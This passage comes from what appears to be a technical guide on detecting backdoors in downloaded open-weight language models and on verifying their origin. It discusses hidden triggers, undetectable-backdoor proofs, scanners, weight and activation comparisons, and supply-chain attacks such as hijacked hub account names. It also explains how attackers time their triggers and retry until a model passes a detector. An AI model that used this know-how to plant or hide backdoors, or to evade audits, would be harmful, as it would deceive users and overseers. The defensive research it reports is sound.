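A check also may no longer hold once the model or the setup changes. A different quantization size from the same download page needs its own check, as does the user's own fine-tuned version. A new computer, or an update that changes how the runtime does its arithmetic, is a reason to repeat at least a short test.

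Agents need to be tested with their tools switched on, using dummy files and a log of every command. Isolating the model, as is usually advised for an untrusted program, can change the conditions of the test. On a Mac, a model in a container usually can't use the graphics processor and runs on the main processor instead, where the arithmetic may differ. It is better to run the model normally and isolate the tools.

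Even a test of the right file on the right machine can miss a backdoor that also needs a trigger. Zhan and colleagues built models that could switch to Chinese when given a three-word phrase, but only after conversion from full precision. In the Q4_K_M format, the phrase worked 78% of the time in Llama-3.1-8B and 38% of the time in Qwen3-4B. Neither model ever switched to Chinese without the phrase.

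## What testing a model's answers can show

Most people decide whether to keep a model by asking it a few dozen questions and seeing whether they like the answers. Concluding from this that the model is safe depends on several assumptions. One is that the user would notice a bad answer, but code with a security hole usually runs, and a false statement about an unfamiliar subject looks like a true one. Another is that the model will stay as it was during the test, which holds only while the user keeps the same file, runtime and computer. The user must also have tried enough prompts, and later prompts must resemble the ones tested. Testing more prompts of the same kind can make up for having tried too few, but it doesn't show how the model will respond to other kinds.

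### How much a clean test run proves

Suppose a model gives faulty answers to a fraction ε of the prompts from some source, such as the questions a particular person asks. If a tester draws n prompts at random from the same source, the chance of seeing no fault is:

P(no fault in n prompts) = (1 − ε)ⁿ

A tester who tries n prompts and finds no fault can be 95% confident that the true fault rate is below about 3/n. That limit is about 3 in 10,000 after 10,000 prompts, but about 6% after 50, which is more than many people try.

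Even a fault rate of 3 in 10,000 can be too high, since someone who sends 20 prompts a day could get about two faulty answers a year. Rarer faults take many more prompts to find. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, shows that finding a fault that affects a fraction ε of prompts, with probability 1 − η, takes at least ln(1/η)/ε random prompts. For a 95% chance of finding a one-in-a-million fault, a tester would need about three million.

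These figures apply only to prompts from the source that the tester sampled. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car that engineers test on data with hardly any snow, and that somebody then drives in a snowy region. Let ε now be the share of test prompts that set off the faulty behaviour, and δ the share in actual use. If those prompts always get a harmful answer and other prompts never do, the rate of harm in use is δ. Srivastava proves that any estimate of this rate from m random test prompts has, in the worst case, an average error of at least:

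(δ/4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ

Suppose one test prompt in a million sets off the behaviour, but one in ten of a user's prompts does. After 10,000 tests, the error is still at least about 2.5 percentage points, because the tester would almost certainly not have seen the behaviour, just as with a harmless model.

### Triggers that testers don't try

A backdoor's trigger can be far rarer than one prompt in a million. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000⁵, or about 3.4 × 10²², possible five-token triggers. Testing all of them at a million per second would take about a billion years, though the search is easier if the backdoor also responds to part of its trigger.

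A trigger has to reach the victim's model to work, so an attacker can't simply choose the rarest one. If the trigger is a phrase that appears in 1% of a user's ordinary prompts, testing about 300 of the user's ordinary prompts gives a 95% chance of finding it. Attackers can avoid detection this way by using a trigger that is certain to appear later, such as a date, or one they place on a web page that an agent reads.

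Testers can at least try likely triggers. A tester who logged the model's commands would have exposed SilentCall by moving the date forward, and JFrog's adapter by switching on a tool for running commands. This works only for triggers that the tester thinks of. In *What the Model Cannot See* (2026), ordinary queries were enough to detect a model's backdoor when the tester knew the trigger, but tests of the model's output failed when the tester did not.

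Some tests look for indirect signs instead. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) describes an audit for models that sort text into categories. The tester asks for the evidence behind each answer, and one check relies on the suspect model to verify that evidence. The experiments covered four families of attack but don't show that the method would work on models that write free text.

### What Goldwasser and colleagues proved

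Better testing can't always solve the problem. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it choose the model's decision on any application by altering the application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount.

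They call such a backdoor undetectable if no efficient program A can tell a backdoored model from an honestly trained one:

|P(A flags a backdoored model) − P(A flags a clean model)| ≈ 0

"Efficient" roughly means that the program's running time stays manageable as the model grows. Goldwasser and colleagues proved one result for testers who can only query the model and another for testers who can also see its weights.

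The result for testers who can only query a model covers classifiers from any training procedure. It uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a message but that anyone can check. The attacker adds to the original model a small network that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the added network determines the output. Otherwise, the original model's answer is returned unchanged. A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the original and altered models differ. The proof assumes only that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse (one-way functions), an assumption most of modern cryptography already depends on.

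Further training may not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that an attacker can rebuild any neural network, at a similar size, so that it gives the same answers but does not change under gradient descent, the standard training method. However, the signature backdoor is not hidden from someone who reads the weights. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) describes the added network as easy to discover that way.

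The result for testers who see the weights covers far fewer models. Its main case is a random Fourier feature model, a simple classifier that computes:

h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

Training sets only the output weights wᵢ. The lists of numbers gᵢ come from a random number generator and never change. The attacker instead draws them from a distribution with a hidden pattern, so that adding the secret key to x moves every cosine by about half a turn. This reverses the sign of each term and therefore the decision. Even with all the weights and the training data, a tester could detect the pattern only by solving certain lattice problems, which cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of random weights. It assumes that finding a hidden cluster in a random graph is hard.

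Neither kind of model resembles a language model. The proofs compare the attacker's random numbers with clean ones from a known distribution, but training changes the weights in all of a language model's dozens of layers, and nobody knows the distribution of clean trained weights. The attack also makes small changes to continuous numerical inputs, which doesn't carry over directly to text because text consists of separate tokens. Goldwasser and colleagues called the construction a proof of concept. In the random Fourier feature version, the key may give little advantage. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that someone without the key can efficiently find stronger ways to fool the model.

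*Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) lists trial prompts, behavioural fingerprinting and benchmarks as the checks available to users of a closed model. Home users who download a model could also analyse its weights, but if they only chat with it, they learn no more than someone without the weights.

Language models can also contain cryptographic backdoors. In 2024 Draguns and colleagues made such backdoors by building cryptographic functions directly into the models' weights. According to Eggen and colleagues, no efficient tester can make these models show the hidden behaviour, even with access to the weights, though the construction does not fully hide that a backdoor exists.

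### Later theory

Researchers have since extended the result about visible weights to more realistic models, but not to ordinary language models. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) proved it for any neural network that the developer obfuscates before release by rewriting it so that nobody can work out how it reaches its answers. With further assumptions, they extended the idea to language models, but they describe their constructions as purely theoretical. Known methods for this kind of obfuscation are far too inefficient to use, and open-weight models don't normally go through it.

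Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) put backdoors in trained image classifiers in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*. These included Vision Transformers, whose design is related to that of language models. On one standard set of images, the backdoor succeeded more than 93% of the time, and three existing detection methods did little better than guessing. The proof of undetectability compares the backdoored weights with the original weights plus random noise. Eggen and colleagues object that weights with such noise do not occur naturally. They built a backdoor for image classifiers without the noise, but only conjecture that it is undetectable.

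Bogdanov and colleagues proved that some backdoors are undetectable even to a tester with unlimited computing power. Their proof applies only to networks whose first layer consists of fixed random numbers, which again excludes ordinary language models.

Defenders have a better chance against backdoors that attackers plant with poisoned examples. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) argues that the attacker's model has to learn the trigger from labelled examples, so a defender with as many similar examples can train another model to recognise it. A trigger too hard for the defender to learn would also be too hard for the attacker's model.

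Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In one experiment, the trigger was a large number at a secret position. The backdoored models applied this rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule combined all 16 positions in a way that is hard to learn, neither set of models did better than chance. The result is less useful to home users, who rarely have examples of the trigger to learn from. It also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly.

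### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user may be able to neutralise a backdoor that nobody can detect. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them. One of their examples is a program that adds numbers but gets 15% of sums wrong. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and asks the program to work out:

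(x + u) + (y − u)

For 20 + 30 with u = 7, the program adds 27 and 23. If an attacker had corrupted its answer to 20 + 30, the corruption would have no effect, because the program never receives that sum. The user repeats the calculation with new random numbers and takes the most common answer, which makes an error very unlikely.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that related methods work when the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain other functions with a simple structure. Correct answers to requests for essays or computer programs have no known structure of this kind, so the method isn't yet available for language models.

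A defender can also check each input for a backdoor trigger as it arrives. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) studied attackers whose method has to work for a randomly chosen trigger. They proved that a defender can efficiently recognise the trigger if the model comes from a class of functions that can be efficiently learned from examples. They also proved that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence works for all circuits of reasonable size. Neither result settles whether an efficient defence exists for language models.

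### Comparing a model with the original

Testing works much better against changes that are always active, provided the tester has something to compare the model with. The best choice is usually the developer's original in the same quantized format, with the same prompts and settings. If the two models show some behaviour at rates p₁ and p₂, the number of answers needed from each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, is about:

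n ≈ 8 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

It is easy to detect that a model's refusals have been removed. In Sokhansanj's tests, modified models complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests and originals with 19.2%. By the formula, detecting a difference that large takes about seven requests to each model, though the formula is rough for such small numbers and 15 would be safer. Detecting a difference as small as the one CrowdStrike found in DeepSeek-R1's code, between 19% and 27.2%, requires about 420 answers on each side and a reliable way to score them. The tester would also have to think of mentioning Tibet in the prompts, because the higher rate came from prompts that did.

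Comparison can also reveal obvious bias, such as a model that keeps recommending one company, and lost capability, which lowers benchmark scores. Fafuła used it to find that abliterated models are more optimistic than the originals, which nobody would have noticed from a single forecast. Comparison is much less likely to catch a single planted fact like the one in PoisonGPT.

### Testing whether two models give the same answers

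Instead of looking for a particular fault, a tester can check whether two models give the same distribution of answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test for people who use a model on somebody else's server and want to know whether it is the one they were promised. The tester sends each prompt to both models several times, because answers normally vary, and counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. The test then calculates:

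D = (average matches within model A) + (average matches within model B) − 2 × (average matches between A and B)

If the models are the same, D should be close to zero. Suppose two answers from the same model match at 12 of 50 positions on average, while answers from different models match at 9. Then D is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. To see whether chance could produce a value this large, the tester shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recalculates D each time.

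With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as quantization and watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical pattern to a model's text. It detected every swap between different models, except that it missed swaps between some pairs of Llama models about a quarter of the time. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 examples, and it could detect fine-tuning on code even though the test prompts came from Wikipedia. In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues tested 31 combinations of four Llama models and nine commercial services, and 11 gave distributions of answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights.

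A home user could run a test of this size on two models in about 20 minutes, on a laptop that produces 20 tokens a second. It might reveal that a publisher who claims only to have converted a model also fine-tuned it. The reference copy needs the same kind of quantization, since rounding alone can cause a mismatch. Even then, a mismatch shows only that the models differ, and the difference may be harmless.

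A match is also limited evidence. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to unofficial services that sell access to well-known models, and found that one service's "GPT-5" answered mathematics and science questions differently from the official model. But the paper warns that passing the test does not certify a service, because the test covers only the samples used. A backdoored model such as Tanveer's edited Phi-2, whose predictions barely changed on ordinary prompts, would very probably pass.

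## What examining the weights can show

Tanveer's edited Phi-2 would very probably pass a test of its answers, but anyone who subtracts the original model's weights from its own can see that something is wrong. Tanveer measured how much each row of each matrix had changed and how unusual that change was:

z = (size of the row's change − average change) / standard deviation of the changes

Tanveer treated any value above 3 as an outlier. The largest in the edited Phi-2 was 226.

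A tester with access to the weights can also see the probability of every possible next token, where a chat window shows only the token the model picked, and can record the numbers the model computes as it reads a prompt. Most importantly, the weights contain the backdoor even when the trigger is not in the prompt.

A backdoor is hard to tell from an ordinary change to the weights. Tanveer made three altered versions of Llama-3.2-3B, one with a backdoor edited directly into the weights, one fine-tuned on poisoned examples and one fine-tuned on harmless examples. Their largest outliers were 20.4, 14.6 and 14.1, so the weight comparison flagged all three. A useful detector has to find a trace of the backdoor that harmless fine-tuning doesn't also leave.

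### Recovering a trigger from the model's memory

Language models memorise some of their training text, and backdoored models often memorise the poisoned examples especially well, including the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues designed their Trigger in the Haystack scanner to exploit this memorisation. It doesn't need the original model or any knowledge of the trigger, and it only runs the suspect model, without training anything.

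The scanner first gives the model the marker that normally comes before a user's message, but no message. The model then generates one, often repeating something from its fine-tuning data. The scanner does this with 510 settings for how the model picks tokens, groups similar outputs and collects the strings that recur in the largest group. This leaves a manageable list of phrases to test.

The scanner then puts each candidate phrase in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates:

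score = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × fit

A low score is suspicious. The attention term measures how much the ordinary prompt's tokens attend to the candidate's tokens, which is very little when the candidate is a trigger. Entropy, −Σ p(y) log p(y), measures how uncertain the model is about the next token y. It is zero when the model is certain and close to zero when a trigger forces a fixed reply. The fit term is the average log-probability, with the candidate present, of the answer the model would have written without it. It falls when the candidate makes the model write something else.

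Finally, the scanner tries the ten lowest-scoring candidates. It flags the model if one of them makes the replies to unrelated questions much more alike, or more than doubles the share of code with security flaws.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models with a backdoor that made them write a fixed hostile sentence, and it detected 36 of them (88%). It also detected five of six models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code. In three of the five misses among the fixed-sentence models, it picked out part of the hostile sentence instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger wasn't among the strings it had collected.

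The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%, at 95% confidence. The reported result also covers only the check for similar replies, so it doesn't show how often the insecure-code check would flag a clean model.

Imprecise triggers make backdoors easier for the scanner to detect, because it only has to find a phrase that activates the backdoor, not the exact trigger. Some of the phrases it recovered from Llama-3.1-8B had almost nothing in common with the real trigger but still activated the backdoor every time. In one of the insecure-code models, the successful phrase was a fragment of program code that didn't resemble the trigger either. Bullwinkel and colleagues count this as a detection, but the fragment may simply have steered the model towards riskier kinds of code, as it might in a clean model.

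Some backdoors have less precise triggers than others, and a defender can't easily guess how precise a given trigger is. One of Lelle's adapters was trained to respond to a mention of one RFC (a numbered document that describes an internet standard). It responded to any mention of an RFC, but not to similar-looking references from ISO or NIST.

Bullwinkel and colleagues mostly studied triggers that are fixed phrases, in models with up to 14 billion weights. They warn that a backdoor could respond to context instead, and that an attacker could train the model to ignore phrases that only resemble the trigger. Their tests also favoured the scanner, since half of the examples they used to plant the backdoors contained the trigger. The model might memorise less if an attacker used fewer examples with the trigger.

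In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) planted a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B that makes it reply with a quotation from the villain Voldemort when a user is obsessively enthusiastic about Harry Potter. Only about 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, and about as many came close to it but had normal answers. When they sampled 512 outputs from the model, only one was related to the backdoor, and that one, a question about the title of the fourth book, would not have activated it.

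Haselhorst and colleagues didn't fully test the scanner. They used only one sampling setting, stopped each output after 30 tokens and left out the later steps. But those later steps can't recover a trigger from outputs that contain nothing like it.

Whether the approach works also depends on how the attacker planted the backdoor. Tanveer ran a smaller version of the leak test on two of the altered Llama models. The model fine-tuned on poisoned examples produced the planted phrase in 31 of 39 outputs, but the trigger in none. The directly edited model, which had no poisoned examples to memorise, produced neither its trigger nor its planted output.

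### Comparing a model's internal activity with a clean model's

Haselhorst and colleagues propose a method that doesn't rely on memorisation. They take a clean model and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect model's internal numbers on thousands of ordinary conversations. Those conversations are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the clean copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The investigator then gives both models a new prompt x and adds up the differences between them, layer by layer:

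difference(x) = Σ ‖h_suspect(x) − h_copy(x)‖

Here h is the list of numbers a layer produces, and the bars stand for the length of the difference between the two lists. A large total means the suspect model is doing something on this prompt that its ordinary behaviour doesn't explain.

They scored 518 groups of ten prompts, each on a different subject. For the Voldemort model, the group about Harry Potter ranked first, even though its prompts didn't express the obsession that activates the backdoor. An investigator who didn't know the trigger would have had a good clue about where to look.

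The method is weaker when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because no ordinary subject is close to it. In two such models, the top groups were instead requests for help with things like bombs and cyberattacks. Haselhorst and colleagues took this as a sign that someone had tampered with the models' refusals, though they accept that any two separately trained chat models will differ somewhat on these requests.

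The method can also point to traits from a developer's own training. In a comparison of the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B with its base model, politically sensitive topics about China ranked first among the 518 groups. A similar comparison of two Llama 2 models showed no such effect. Like CrowdStrike's results for DeepSeek-R1, this finding doesn't establish whether anyone intended the trait.

The output is a ranking that a person has to interpret, and even a clean model has a top-ranked group. Some prompt groups were also deliberately close to the triggers, so a more general collection of prompts might give weaker clues.

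Haselhorst and colleagues tested an attacker who knew about the method and trained the Voldemort model to look normal inside. They concluded that the attacker had to give up the backdoor to hide it. In one version, however, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st while the backdoor still worked 48% of the time, which might be enough for an attacker who wants to steal passwords.

### Reading the change in the weights

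Another approach is to compare a fine-tuned model's weights with the original's to work out what the fine-tuning taught it. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) tested this with a backdoor that makes the model write code that sends its web requests to a different address. Bulut fine-tuned Gemma 3 270M, a very small model, hundreds of times with and without the backdoor.

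For each fine-tuned model, a script produced a one-page summary of the tokens that the change affected most. Half of the page came from this calculation on part of the model's last layer:

score(v, t) = E_v · [f₁(e_t) − f₀(e_t)]

Here e_t is the list of numbers that represents token t, f₀ and f₁ are the layer's calculation before and after fine-tuning, and E_v is the list the model uses to rate v as a possible next token. A high score means that fine-tuning has made v more likely where the model would normally write t. On one page, for example, the attacker's ending for a web address had a high score where the normal ending belonged. None of 22 clean fine-tunes had this change.

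GPT-6 Astra then read each page with a few sentences about what the fine-tuning was meant to do. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models (85%) and described the change correctly in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models (2.2%). It found 15 of 16 backdoors when 22% of the training examples were poisoned, but only 11 of 16 when 4% were.

The method was much worse at detecting backdoors it wasn't designed for. GPT-6 Astra flagged 6 of 15 models that sent an extra request and none of 12 that changed a single character of the address. Another language model suggested two more harmful changes, and GPT-6 Astra flagged 2 of the 16 models that had learned them.

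It also flagged none of 48 models with backdoored adapters. These adapters changed only the attention part of each layer, so the half of Bulut's summary that had been most informative was empty. Other ways of reading an adapter may do better.

Bulut got better results by running the models. He gave the original and the fine-tuned model six ordinary tasks with correct answers, and a script listed the tokens that fine-tuning had made at least twice as likely at each point in the text. With this list, GPT-6 Astra flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored models and 41 of the 48 backdoored adapters. None of the tasks contained the trigger, but fine-tuning had made the attacker's address slightly more likely even without it. A user reading the model's replies would probably never notice this change.

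Language models can also investigate the weights with their own tools. Bulut, Zeng and colleagues let two language models examine and run 114 models with edited neurons. GPT-6 Astra flagged 73% of them and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 56%. Of 103 unedited public models, GPT-6 Astra flagged one and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged two. But GPT-6 Astra gave no verdict on the other 102, rather than identifying them as unedited.

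Detectors made specifically for adapters look at simpler properties. An adapter's change to a matrix, BA, combines a small number of directions, each with a strength called a singular value. *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) describes a detector that doesn't run the model. According to the abstract, it measures how concentrated and how varied the singular values are, and flags adapters that deviate from the normal pattern. For each of three small base models, the researchers calibrated it on 400 clean adapters and used 100 poisoned ones. It separated the two groups cleanly.

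Bulut points out a gap in such tests. The clean adapters apparently did ordinary tasks, and none had learned a harmless rule as narrow as a backdoor. For instance, a company might want its model to replace an old web address with a new one, and a detector with no information about the rule's purpose could wrongly flag it as an attack.

CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models*, published in November 2026, describes a two-stage check. As Bulut explains it, the scanner first identifies the tokens that fine-tuning promotes, then searches for a trigger only in models that look suspicious. This should save a lot of computing, since searching for triggers is the slow part.

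A home user often gets an adapter already merged into a quantized model. To recover the adapter, they would have to subtract the original weights, and rounding from quantization would make the result inexact.

Researchers also use sparse autoencoders, which express the numbers a model computes as it processes text as a combination of a few recognisable features. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) applied them to models with a harmless backdoor, in which a trigger in the prompt switches the output from English to French or German. Some features identified prompts with the trigger almost perfectly, but the researchers had to know the trigger already, because they found these features by comparing prompts with and without it. Many features that recognised the trigger also had no control over the output, and the backdoor still worked when they were switched off. The technique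 is currently more useful for understanding a known backdoor than for finding an unknown one.

### Why most alarms could be false

A detector that rarely makes mistakes can still produce mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. Let π be the share of models with a backdoor, t the share of those that the detector flags, and f the share of clean models that it flags. The chance that an alarm is real is:

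πt / [πt + (1 − π)f]

Nobody knows how common backdoors are, but suppose that 10 of 100,000 models have one. With Bulut's rates, t is 40/47 and f is 7/320, so the detector would correctly flag about 8.5 models and wrongly flag about 2,190. Only about one alarm in 260 would be real. If one model in 100 had a backdoor, 28% of alarms would be real, so the detector is much more useful on models that somebody already has reason to suspect.

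Repeating the check wouldn't help much. When Bulut submitted 31 pages a second time, GPT-6 Astra gave each one the same verdict as before. Adding a different check is more useful. In Bulut's experiments, 39 of the 47 backdoored models failed both the weight summary and the comparison of probabilities, and the comparison flagged only 1 of 160 clean models. If the two methods' false alarms are unrelated, counting only models that fail both would leave about 8 real alarms and 14 false ones. This estimate is rough because it depends on the comparison's single false alarm.

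In the same example, the absence of an alarm would lower the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 66,000. This holds only for the kind of backdoor that Bulut designed the summary to reveal. For the one-character change, which the summary never revealed, the chance would stay about the same.

Tanveer's scanner tries rare tokens as possible triggers, looks for unusual internal activity, and checks whether the output contains something like a request to run a program. In a test on 22 model files, it marked four of the five backdoored files as backdoored and the fifth as suspicious. It marked none of the 17 clean files as backdoored, but it marked all of them as suspicious, so it didn't clear any model. Tanveer had also adjusted the scanner's rules using the same files, so it may do worse on new ones.

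To be 95% confident that a detector wrongly flags fewer than one clean model in 10,000, researchers would have to run it on about 30,000 clean models without a false alarm. Bulut's main test, the largest described here with a reported false-alarm rate, used 320.

### What inspection requires

| Method | Clean model needed for comparison? | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked training text (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | No | Access to attention and probabilities, 510 outputs per model |
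| Matching internal activity (Haselhorst and colleagues) | Yes, preferably from the same family | A fine-tuning run for each suspect, a person to interpret the ranking |
| Summary of the weight change (Bulut) | Yes, the original | Dozens of clean fine-tunes, a strong language model, a reliable description of the intended change |
| Triage scanner (Tanveer) | Optional | A person to review every suspicious file |
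| Adapter statistics (*Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*) | No | Hundreds of known adapters for each base model |
| Sparse autoencoders (Antoun and colleagues) | No | A known trigger, specialist hardware and skills |

A hub is best placed to meet the technical requirements because it stores many originals and their derivatives, can afford the hardware, and could check a model once for everyone who downloads it. Microsoft offers malware scanning for high-visibility models in Foundry, its platform for AI models, but this kind of scan can't find a backdoor in the weights.

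Checking models on a hub is difficult because there are so many and none comes with a trustworthy description. In spring 2026, people were adding roughly 9,200 GGUF models to Hugging Face each month. At Bulut's false-alarm rate, these would produce about 200 false alarms a month, if the method worked on quantized files at all. Bulut also assumes that the description of the intended change is correct. When the description permitted the redirect, GPT-6 Astra flagged only 1 of the 47 backdoored models. On a hub, the publisher writes the description, so a malicious publisher could write one that permits the backdoor.

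A firm that pays a contractor to fine-tune a model is in a much better position. It knows which original model the contractor started from and what the change should be. It also has only a few models to check, so it can investigate every alarm if it has staff who can do the work.

Few individuals can do any of this. One high-end Mac was enough for Bulut to fine-tune and check all 1,520 test models in 38.5 hours, but the models people use at home are often ten or more times larger. Haselhorst and colleagues used data-centre graphics cards to inspect models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The open-weight model that Bulut ran locally as a reviewer flagged none of the 47 backdoored models, so a home user would probably have to pay for a commercial model. Someone who can program and has a computer with enough memory to run both the original and the derivative could try Bulut's comparison of probabilities,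 but it can find a backdoor only if the chosen tasks include the kind of text that the backdoor changes.

People who run agents have more to check than the weights. Matsuoka (2026) points out in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that an agent with a clean model can later pick up a dormant malicious instruction, for example from its stored memory or a plugin. Scanning the model beforehand can't prevent this.

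An attacker who knows how the detector works is a problem for all these users. Neither Bulut nor Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their methods against such an attacker, and Haselhorst and colleagues did so for only one backdoor. An attacker who can run the detector privately can keep making new versions of the backdoored model until one passes. Bulut's method missed 7 of 47 backdoored models, so if each new version had the same chance of passing, the attacker would need about seven attempts on average.

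## What hashes, signatures and records of origin prove

A user who can't inspect a model's weights may still be able to find out who produced them. Good evidence of origin would show whether a copy of Phi-3.5-mini matches Microsoft's release and, if not, who changed it. Methods range from comparing two files to keeping signed records of each step in a model's production.

### Comparing hashes

A file's fingerprint is called a hash. SHA-256, the usual kind for models, produces 256 bits, which software displays as 64 characters. Changing one byte of a two-gigabyte model gives a completely different hash, and nobody has published a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

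The value of comparing hashes depends on where the expected hash came from. *Caleta* (2026), which describes a tool for recording how people run local models, reserves the term "authenticated provenance" for methods that establish through a trusted channel who supplied a file or its record. A hash beside the download button doesn't do this, because someone who uploads a malicious file can publish its hash too. Tanveer makes the same point, calling the hashes checksums. Downloads of Mir2k's models would have matched any hashes Mir2k had listed.

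A hash from somewhere else can be much more useful. Suppose somebody had recommended one of Mir2k's models to a friend before the template changed, and had also sent the file's hash. If the friend had downloaded the model after the change, the hashes would not have matched, because the template is part of the GGUF file. The friend would have known the file was different, but not whether the change was malicious, since fixing a typo in the template would also have changed the hash.

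### How model signing works

A digital signature lets a publisher vouch for many files without sending users a separate hash for each. The publisher signs with a private key that they keep secret, and anyone can check the result with the matching public key:

signature = Sign(private key, hash)

Check(public key, hash, signature) = valid or invalid

An attacker who breaks into a hub can replace both a model and its listed hash, but can't sign the new hash without the publisher's private key. The user still needs to know which public key belongs to the publisher.

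*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format for signing models, published by the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. The signing program hashes each file in the model's folder, lists the hashes and signs the list. It stores the signature in a separate file, so the model doesn't change. The verification program recalculates the hashes, compares them with the list and checks the signature.

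According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), publishers commonly sign only some parts of a model folder, such as the weights. Someone can then alter the templates and settings without invalidating the signature. Signing the whole folder and checking the signature when the model runs would have prevented the attack in that paper. A signature on a GGUF file does cover the template, because the file contains both the weights and the template.

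Publishers can manage their own keys or use Sigstore, a signing service that relies on existing accounts. The publisher logs in, for example with a company email account, and the account provider issues a token that confirms the login. Sigstore then issues a certificate that links this identity to a signing key. As Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains, the certificate is valid only long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a transparency log, a public record that people can add to but not delete from. The publisher uploads the certificate and proof of the log entry with the model, so users can still verify the signature after the certificate expires.

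A valid signature proves only that somebody signed the model, unless the user specifies whose signature to expect. IBM tells users of its Granite models to check for the identity granite.preview@ibm.com.

The user also has to trust the account provider and Sigstore. Sigstore's *Security model* describes a system whose root keys are held by five people from different companies and academic institutions. Even if all five act properly, an attacker who takes over a publisher's account can sign as that publisher. The log would record the false signature, but the publisher would have to monitor the log to notice it.

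### Who signs models, and who checks

Some large publishers now sign models. NVIDIA signs every version of the models it hosts in its NGC catalogue, while IBM offers signatures for Granite as an experimental feature. There seems to be no recent count of signed models across Hugging Face as a whole.

Checking signatures is less convenient than making them. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that even companies running models on servers have to set up the check on downloaded models by hand. To check a Granite model, a home user has to download the complete files with Git, a version-control tool, then install a Python package and run a command. Few people who choose a model from a menu are likely to do this.

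Hubs could handle most of the signing. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment with Google's hub Kaggle, which signed models automatically as people uploaded them and showed visitors the result. Each signature used the uploader's Kaggle identity. An impostor's account would get valid signatures too, so OpenSSF goes too far when it claims that users no longer have to guess whether a model came from Meta or a "spoofed account".

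### Impostors and abandoned names

PoisonGPT came from an account whose name differed from the real publisher's by one letter. The fake Privacy Filter that HiddenLayer found came from an account called Open-OSS, not from OpenAI's. If either impostor had signed the model, the signature would have been valid and would have correctly identified the impostor's account, but the user would still have had to notice that it was the wrong account.

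In September 2025 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated an attack that works even when the user has the right model name. Hugging Face identifies a model by its account name and model name. When an organisation deletes its account, anyone can register the old account name and upload a different model at the same address. Software that fetches the model by name will then download the new owner's version.

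Users may notice a deletion, because the address stops working until somebody takes it over. They are less likely to notice if the organisation first transfers the model to another account. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so the old address still works after the organisation deletes its old account. If an attacker registers that account name and creates a model with the same name, the redirect stops and users get the attacker's model without interruption.

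Unit 42 found models with abandoned account names in the catalogues of two cloud services, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. It registered one name from each and uploaded a model that opened a reverse shell. When Unit 42 deployed these models through the catalogues, it gained access to the environments where they ran. Vertex AI had listed its model as verified. Google began daily scans for orphaned models after Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025.

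Unit 42 also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models under names anyone could register. It did not measure how many of these projects attackers had exploited. It tested cloud services rather than home computers, but a desktop application that fetches models by name could have the same weakness.

A signature tied only to an account name on the hub might not help if an attacker has taken over that name. A signature tied to an email address at the organisation's own domain would be safer, as long as the organisation keeps control of the domain.

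### Fixing a download to one version

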